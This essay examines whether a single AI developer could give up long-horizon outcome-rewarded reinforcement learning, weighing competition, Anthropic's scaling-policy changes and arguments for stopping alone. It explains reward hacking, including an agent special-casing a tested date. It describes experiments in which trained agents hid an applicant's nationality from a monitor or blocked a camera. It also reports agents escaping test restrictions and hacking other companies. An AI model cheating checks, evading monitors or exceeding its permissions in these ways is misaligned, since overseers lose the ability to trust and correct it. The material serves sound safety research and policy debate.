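# Whether one AI developer can give up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training: competition, national rivalry and coordination

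## What this training is, and what giving it up would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. AI companies use this method to train agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running a command or editing a file. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the reward.

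Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable available. Their agents now take on tasks that last hours or days, and developers usually train such agents by rewarding the end result. Some researchers expect this training to produce agents that cheat or seek power, and want developers to limit it. A company that did so while its rivals carried on might lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops. How much it would lose depends partly on which part of the training it gave up.

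*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the short history of this practice into three phases. From 2022, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to make chatbots more agreeable. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored whole answers of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers then turned to mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and a single answer could run past 30,000 tokens. Since 2024 they have applied the same method to agents. An episode now runs from ten to more than a hundred turns and can use a million tokens, and the reward still comes once, at the end.

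### Outcome rewards and long horizons

Two properties of this training are in dispute. It is outcome-rewarded, meaning the training signal depends only on whether the final result of a task is judged good. It is also long-horizon reinforcement learning, meaning the reward at the end of a long series of actions shapes the earlier ones.

The second property comes from the quantity that the algorithm maximises. Write r(i) for the reward at step i of an episode that ends at step T. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i that leads to the largest expected total of

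r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T),

often with later terms counting for slightly less. With a pure outcome reward every term except the last is zero, so the final verdict decides the credit for everything before it.

Developers often run several attempts at the same task and compare them. One common rule gives each attempt its own result minus the average result of the others. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every action in a successful attempt gets a credit of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and every action in a failed one gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. *My FAULT* (2026) tries to fix this weakness. All-fail groups are a real problem on long programming jobs because one minor error can invalidate a whole attempt (Liu, Wang and colleagues, *SPROUT*, 2026).

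### One software repair, rewarded three ways

Suppose an agent has to fix a billing program that prints the wrong date on invoices issued at the end of a month. It has the code, a few tests that fail now and should pass after the repair, and many tests that already pass and should keep passing. At action 40 it finds the faulty function. At action 150 it breaks an unrelated feature, which it fixes at action 170. At action 220, instead of correcting the date calculation, it adds a special case for the one date that the tests check. At action 300 it submits its work, and every test passes.

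An outcome reward gives all 300 actions the same credit. Training strengthens the useful search at action 40, the blunder at 150 and the trick at 220. Had the tests failed, it would have weakened all three. This crude method works over many episodes because useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures, and blunders appear less often. But the trick also appears more often in successes. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it.

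A process reward is a training signal for each step, based on whether an overseer approves of it. Here the overseer, a person or another model, would mark action 40 up and action 150 down, and would also mark down the trick at action 220 if it noticed. Some methods score steps from test results instead. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reruns the tests after every change to the code, credits the action that moved a test from failing to passing, and penalises the one that broke something. It also gives credit for opening relevant files, but only once per file, so that an agent cannot earn more by rereading the same one. This sorts good steps from bad much better than a single verdict does, but it would still reward the trick at action 220, because that trick did turn a failing test into a passing one.

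Process rewards also keep the long horizon unless the developer shortens it separately. Cui and colleagues add their step scores to the outcome reward and credit part of each score to earlier actions. If training adds up approval over the whole episode, it can still reinforce a move at action 50 whose only use is to make action 250 look good.

Short-horizon training on a reviewer's approval removes that benefit. The reviewer scores each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the job, before seeing its results, and training applies that score only to that action. Action 40 still earns credit, because a reviewer can see why finding the function matters. The final test results count only toward action 300. The special case at action 220 earns credit only if the reviewer approves of it, which a careless reviewer might.

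### Why the practice worries some researchers

The aims that such training could instil are a larger worry than tricks for passing tests. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the scoring rule responds only to what it detects. Strong enough training would then favour agents that misbehave whenever they can get away with it. He expects it also to favour acquiring money, computing power and freedom from control, since these help with almost any task. The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* adds that rewards for final results teach planning ahead and give a model an incentive to produce written reasoning that hides its real reasoning. Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubts that any of this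 leads to a bid for power at present training lengths. In an interview published in June 2026, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that developers will train over a week or a month at most, so the default prediction is an agent that grabs what reward it can within that time. Taking over the world serves much longer-term goals. Shah grants that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, but he sees no argument for expecting it to. The behaviour developers have reported since then looks more like cheating than a bid for power. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks. To finish its tasks, it kept looking for ways around the restrictions of its test environment where earlier models had given up. OpenAI did not state how long the training episodes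 were, and Shah's argument depends on that length.

### MONA, the clearest alternative

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worked out the short-horizon approach in detail. (Shah is the paper's senior author.) The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In place of the long sum above, the agent at step i maximises only

r(i) + a(i),

where r(i) is the immediate reward and a(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still behave in a far-sighted way, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's judgement, since training no longer supplies any from real results. Using a formal diagram of causes and incentives, the team proved that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to influence every later state and reward in the episode, while MONA gives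 it a reason to influence only the present ones.

The researchers tested this in three small settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they assigned credit for them. In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests but nothing extra for making them thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a set of good tests the researchers held back.

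In the second experiment, which tested concealment, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality undetected through the tone of its summary, describing identical finances more warmly for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decision. The third experiment used a simple grid game, Camera Dropbox, in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes.

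MONA's approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signalling came back. MONA therefore can't use step scores like those of Cui and colleagues, which come straight from test results, or much of the current work on making long-horizon training more efficient. It also doesn't stop a cheat that fits inside a single action, such as hard-coding the expected answers.

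MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, and an overseer scoring moves by how sensible they looked would have marked it down. In theory, MONA need not have this drawback, since the team proved that it finds the best possible strategy when the overseer is perfectly far-sighted, but nobody has such an overseer. In January 2025, well before the incidents of 2026, they advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, partly for that reason and partly because they thought those systems posed limited danger. Byrnes worries about ordinary training, but he also sets MONA aside because he expects it to limit capabilities too much. He thinks that training to date has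 shared some of MONA's features, which has helped to limit the damage, and that developers may drop those features in pursuit of capability.

Later work has not settled how much performance a developer would lose by giving up this training. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the published data that the ordinary agent in the grid game cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned its judgements from examples. The best such run also produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer. These runs lasted a few thousand training steps at most, while the original used about a million, so the poor result may reflect short training more than a weak overseer. None of these experiments tested anything close to an agent taking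 300 actions in a real code base, which is the case a frontier developer would care about.

### Forms of restraint

A developer that wanted to limit the practice could do so in at least four ways.

- It could cap the length of training episodes, in actions or in hours. Outcome rewards would survive on short tasks. A looser variant lets episodes run long but stops credit from flowing back more than a fixed number of steps. In the grid game, lengthening that span made cheating more likely and tended to improve performance.
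- It could refuse to train on outcome-only rewards. Much depends on the wording here, because a developer could add a few process rewards to the final verdict, comply with the rule, and keep the incentive that MONA removes.
- It could cap the share of its computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. Byrnes's argument gives this some support: he thinks a model's good behaviour comes largely from its earlier training on human text, and that more reinforcement learning dilutes it.
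- It could delay a training run until its safeguards improve, and then train as before.

Who else accepts the limit also matters. Under unilateral restraint, a developer limits its own training whatever its rivals do. Under conditional restraint, it promises to limit its training if its rivals verifiably limit theirs. Under joint restraint, two or more developers agree to limit their training. A legal requirement binds every developer within a government's reach, provided someone can define the practice well enough to enforce the requirement.

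### What developers have announced

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced a standing limit on episode length, outcome rewards or reinforcement learning's share of computing power. Developers have instead announced delays, nearly all of them unilateral.

OpenAI came closest to giving up this training. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI also said that it was improving the models that score its agents to better detect and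 discourage unsafe behaviour, but it announced no limit on outcome rewards or episode length. In July, the company had reported taking a similar approach to its long-running model. It suspended internal access, added monitoring, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long attempts, and then restored limited access.

Anthropic had maintained that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. By 1 September it had paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that this too was a temporary halt to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November the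 company put off the start of its next model until at least January. It also reported that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The postponed work is pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so the delay does not change the reinforcement learning that follows.

The industry calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies had signed a letter titled Pacing the Frontier by mid-August, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because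 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the law to set speed limits instead, and presents his company's own measures as voluntary first steps towards that. Even these modest delays put a company at a competitive disadvantage, which Lotz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge.

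## The argument that a careful developer should not stop alone

Anthropic argues that some developers are less careful than others, and that a careful company that stops alone leaves the most powerful AI to them. If all developers were equally careful, losing ground to competitors would mostly be a problem for a company's shareholders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer carry out safety research.

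In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's approach a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly fast. He argues that a company should build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something that companies compete on, a competition he calls a race to the top. In his November essay, he explains how this works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

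### The premises

People who make this argument usually have a complete stop in mind, but it applies to any costly restraint. For a company that is thinking of giving up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training, it rests on five premises:

- The company's models become weaker than its rivals' models.
- Customers leave for the better models, and staff and political influence follow.
- Rivals carry on with the training.
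- Those rivals are less careful.
- A place at the frontier lets a company do safety research and influence policy in ways that it otherwise could not.

If all five hold, restraint does harm in two ways. A less careful company becomes more likely to build the most powerful systems, and the careful one loses its means of making the others safer.

A complete stop would weaken a company's models relative to its rivals'. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half the lead. A limit on one training method might weaken its models much less than a stop, or nearly as much if customers mainly want agents for long tasks. No developer appears to have published a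 measurement of this effect at frontier scale, so the claim that a developer would fall behind is much better supported for a stop than for a cap on episode length or a switch to MONA.

A company with weaker models could lose the revenue that pays for computing power and the researchers who want to work on the best systems. But if people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, as Amodei's account of recruitment suggests, some kinds of restraint may attract staff.

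The claim that rivals would carry on is a prediction. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while the others moved ahead, had not yet arisen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, and later said the industry might have to pace development. So at least one rival will slow down after a serious incident of its own, but this is weak evidence about what it would do if a competitor stopped.

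The premise that rivals are less careful is in tension with the idea of a race to the top. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. The more Anthropic raises its rivals' standards, the less it matters who leads. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe. Every frontier developer could make the same argument about the others, but they cannot all be the most careful.

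Amodei argues that safety researchers can learn far more about how AI can go wrong from today's models than they could from those of 2023. Slowing down then to study alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good reason to have access to powerful models, but a company that stopped would still have the ones it had built. Those would become less useful for research only as its rivals built more capable ones.

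The record on policy influence is mixed. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks like its own helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. In the same announcement, it conceded that safety had not yet gained much support in US federal politics.

Amodei accepts that a company can encourage good practice without leading, though less powerfully, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practice. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Someone who shares Amodei's view that careful development can make the risks very small would judge it differently.

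### An illustrative risk calculation

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose that one developer ends up building the most powerful systems, and that the risk is the chance that this ends in catastrophe. Let p be the probability that the careful developer leads, c the risk if it does, and r the risk if a rival leads instead. The total risk is

p × c + (1 − p) × r.

Suppose the careful developer has a 0.4 chance of leading if it carries on, and that the risk is 0.10 if it leads and 0.20 if a rival does. The total risk is then 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the developer stops, suppose its chance of leading falls to 0.1 and the risk if it leads falls to 0.02. The table shows how the total risk in this case depends on the rivals.

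| Illustrative case | p | c | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer carries on | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| It stops, and rivals are as risky as before | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.182 |
| It stops, and a cooler race makes rivals safer | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.155 |
| It stops, and rivals become more reckless | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.200 |
| It accepts a milder limit and keeps more of its lead | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.146 |

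With these numbers, stopping raises the total risk if rivals don't change and lowers it if their risk drops to 0.17. The break-even point is about 0.176, so rivals would have to become about an eighth safer for stopping to reduce the total risk. The careful developer's own improvement from 0.10 to 0.02 barely changes the total, because a developer that has stopped would rarely lead.

Nobody can estimate the rivals' risk to within two or three percentage points, and it is unclear whether that risk would rise or fall if Anthropic stopped. With less competition, rivals might take more time over safety. But if Anthropic's research and example have been making them safer, losing both could make them more dangerous.

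The last row is the most relevant to a limit on long-horizon training. It assumes that the limit makes the developer's own systems as safe as stopping entirely would, but leaves the developer a 0.3 chance of leading. Total risk then falls even if rivals change nothing, and with the other numbers fixed, this holds as long as the developer's chance of leading stays above about 0.22. An argument against stopping therefore does not necessarily apply to giving up one method. Whether it does depends on how much of the lead the method provides and how much of the danger it causes, and nobody has good estimates of either.

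Informal versions of the argument often leave out how rivals would respond. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and perhaps 60% if anyone else does. He concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet. That conclusion holds provided that the 60% stays the same after Anthropic stops.

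### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised something close to stopping alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the first version, published in September 2023, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. If it could not meet that level in time, it would pause. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping that governments would be helping to enforce such safeguards by the time it needed them.

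The pledge had an exception, which Anthropic widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that in 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

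In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risks in question.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic cited a collective action problem: the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one company's restraint cannot keep it low. The announcement gave three more specific reasons.

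- Tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies remained ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
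- One company might find the higher safety levels impossible to meet. Anthropic pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

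The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards. It had also promised strong protection for more capable models against theft by states, but this is now a recommendation. The company promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, ahead of a January 2027 target.

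An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations:

- If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
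- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the case at issue in the argument against stopping alone. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic might pause in other situations too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it, which leaves the decision to the company. The other revisions were smaller. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological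 and chemical weapons. In July it reduced guaranteed access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The July version also redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic uses to decide whether a model is highly capable. The threshold is met if, for example, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached that point. The appendix may therefore now matter in practice. But with US rivals only a few months apart, Anthropic would struggle to show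 that no competitor will soon have a similar model, so its promise to delay when in the lead probably doesn't apply.

Amodei presented the delay announced on 30 November as a proactive choice. Constantin lists other costly steps that Anthropic has taken alone. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, after moving dozens in earlier months. The company evidently thinks it can show some restraint even if its rivals do not, but it wants them to join a larger slowdown. The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

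### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic lost trust over the change. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made its pledge look more binding than it was, and they agree that it gave this impression and failed to correct it. They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Breaking a public pledge would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention.

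Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answered the charge in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic had bound itself. His defence fits the second version of the policy much better than the first. A reader in 2023 would not have expected the exception for extreme emergencies to cover ordinary competition from companies with weaker safeguards.

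Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but became more positive. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which in its own view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the risks it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. They still think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

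They also argue that if the problem is collective, as Anthropic argues, the company should push harder for regulation than it had by March 2026. Amodei's November proposals for federal law partly answer this criticism.

### The commercial interest behind the argument

The people who say that a careful company must stay at the frontier make a lot of money if it does. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) noted that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares began trading eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei's warning in January that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year. "This is the trap", he wrote, because so much money makes any restraint very difficult.

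None of this makes the argument wrong, because whether rivals would carry on, and whether they are less careful, does not depend on who profits from the answer. Williams and Freund, who have no stake in Anthropic's sales that would explain their view, also think the collective action problem is real. Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

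Anthropic's interest is still a good reason to ask for independent evidence, because much of what outsiders know about its caution, and what it loses by delaying, comes from the company itself. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders cannot answer that question from the company's public statements. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's. They could answer it if they can see how the company uses its computing power and are free to publish what they find.

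## The argument for stopping alone

Some critics of Anthropic's position think a developer should stop dangerous work even if every rival carries on. The blogger Scott Alexander named this view "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) in *Against SURA* (2026), which argues against it. As he describes it, the view also holds that employees who worry about AI should resign whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, he wants the companies that care most about alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) to get as far ahead as they can, pause together just before superintelligence, and use their lead for safety research.

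That debate is about stopping AI development altogether, but some of its arguments are stronger as arguments for giving up only long-horizon outcome-rewarded training.

### Complicity

If it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, it is still wrong when others would build it anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks the people who continue must show that they have a very good reason. He does not generally judge actions by rules of duty, but he thinks building such a thing would break those rules.

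Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many safety researchers feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in the 1970s. A chemist who opposes chemical weapons can take a job developing them, knowing that a more zealous chemist will get it if he refuses. Someone who looks only at results would tell him to take the job. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for their own actions.

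Alexander rejects the comparison with ordinary wrongdoing. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he likens stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering, or to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with a story in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government. A second militia is arming to overthrow it first, and promises that it will then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had foiled one group should reward the other.

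Pace's story is closer to the AI case than the Ukraine example is in one respect, because Ukraine's weapons threaten an invader, while an AI company that risks a catastrophe risks it for everyone, including people who never agreed. But the government in his story can arrest both groups, so the story supports regulation better than it supports stopping alone. His last example involves no government. In it, a company working on AI safety starts building a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its rival's.

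The complicity argument does not depend on how rivals respond. In the earlier illustrative calculation, stopping raised the total risk slightly when rivals changed nothing, but a strict believer in this argument would stop anyway. Fewer people would accept stopping if the increase were large.

The argument depends on how dangerous the company's own work is. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.) If he is right, a developer training agents today may not be doing the wrong in question. Even if he is wrong, a company could largely meet its duty by giving up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training, provided that this training causes most of the danger. It could still sell other models, so this is a much smaller demand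 than SURA makes.

### Every developer thinks it is the careful one

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, criticises the companies' reasons for racing. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company believes it must develop the technology before the others, because each claims that it alone will use it morally.

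Suppose that there are three developers. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the safest one leads and 20% if either of the others does, and all three are sure that they are the safest. Two of them are wrong. If none has better evidence than the others, each should give itself a one-in-three chance of being the safest. The expected risk from its own lead is then

(10% + 20% + 20%) / 3 ≈ 16.7%,

and the expected risk from a rival's lead is the same. Staying ahead no longer makes anyone safer, so even a small benefit from a slower race would favour stopping.

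Better evidence would change this result. One developer may really be more careful, and outside assessments could show it. The calculation only rules out a company's good opinion of itself as evidence. This weakens the premise that rivals are less careful, but what happens after a company stops still depends on those rivals.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a moral argument from the same symmetry. He starts from the principle, which he takes from the Golden Rule and Kant, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. He also borrows a distinction from Alexander's older essays between asymmetric weapons such as reasoned debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin sees nothing asymmetric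 in a plan to build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. He compares Alexander's careful version of the plan with an openly domineering post by an American entrepreneur and concludes that the two are basically the same.

As a rule of conduct, this holds whatever rivals do, but it does not favour stopping alone over stopping only if others do. If every developer followed the rule "stop if the others stop", and could trust the others to follow it, they would all stop. Alexander can fairly say that he favours such a bargain and objects only to surrendering once it has failed. A rule of stopping alone also has a drawback when only some developers accept it, because the ones who drop out are those most willing to act on moral arguments.

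### How one developer speeds up the others

A leading company adds to the race even if it never wins. It trains staff who later work elsewhere. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pre-training research at Anthropic and OpenAI before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. A leading company also shows others which methods work, sometimes without publishing much. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* used scattered reports and OpenAI's statements about an earlier model, o1, to infer that reinforcement learning was probably a key part of the company's newest models. Rivals can also learn from a finished product through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Commercial success encourages investors to fund competitors that use the same methods.

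This argument is about consequences, and the size of the effect is unknown. A company that stops cannot take back what it has already taught others. Many methods for improving long-horizon training have been published, including the step-scoring method of Cui and colleagues. Decker expects trailing companies to catch up with leaders that pause and then to take more risks, since he thinks companies need a lead to take precautions. Stopping could also help rivals at first if researchers left to continue the work at other companies.

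To address that last problem, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that the company keep its capability researchers on staff and move them to alignment and product work. A company could also give its rivals less help without giving up any training, by publishing less or making its models harder to distil. Concern about speeding up rivals is therefore a reason for secrecy as well as for giving up the training.

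If a company gave up outcome-rewarded training on long tasks and still made good money, it would show investors that its competitors could do the same. But if it lost its customers, investors would learn to avoid restraint.

### Refusal as a warning

AI companies often say that their technology could be catastrophic while continuing to build it, so listeners can reasonably wonder whether they mean it. Amodei writes that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. Giving up something valuable is more convincing than warnings alone, because a company that was exaggerating would be much less likely to do it.

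Invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a company sincerely believes its warnings. A sincere company would warn the public with probability 0.9, and an exaggerating one with probability 0.6. Hearing a warning raises the official's confidence in the company's sincerity only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Now suppose a sincere company would give up a profitable training method with probability 0.2, and an exaggerating one with probability 0.01. Seeing a company give it up raises the official's confidence that the company is sincere to about 0.95. The official still has to decide whether the company is right about the danger.

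Coxon's resignation is recent evidence that costly warnings get attention. He left two months before his shares in Anthropic vested and accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon's statement drew more than 115 million views and that lawmakers began calling for regulation.

But the shares he gave up may not explain the reaction. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, kept his job after putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and writing that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The resignation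 also came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when the public had an obvious reason to listen.

A company's refusal could have more influence than one employee's, although rivals might attribute it to a weak product. Giving up one training method would also be harder for outsiders to notice and confirm than a complete stop.

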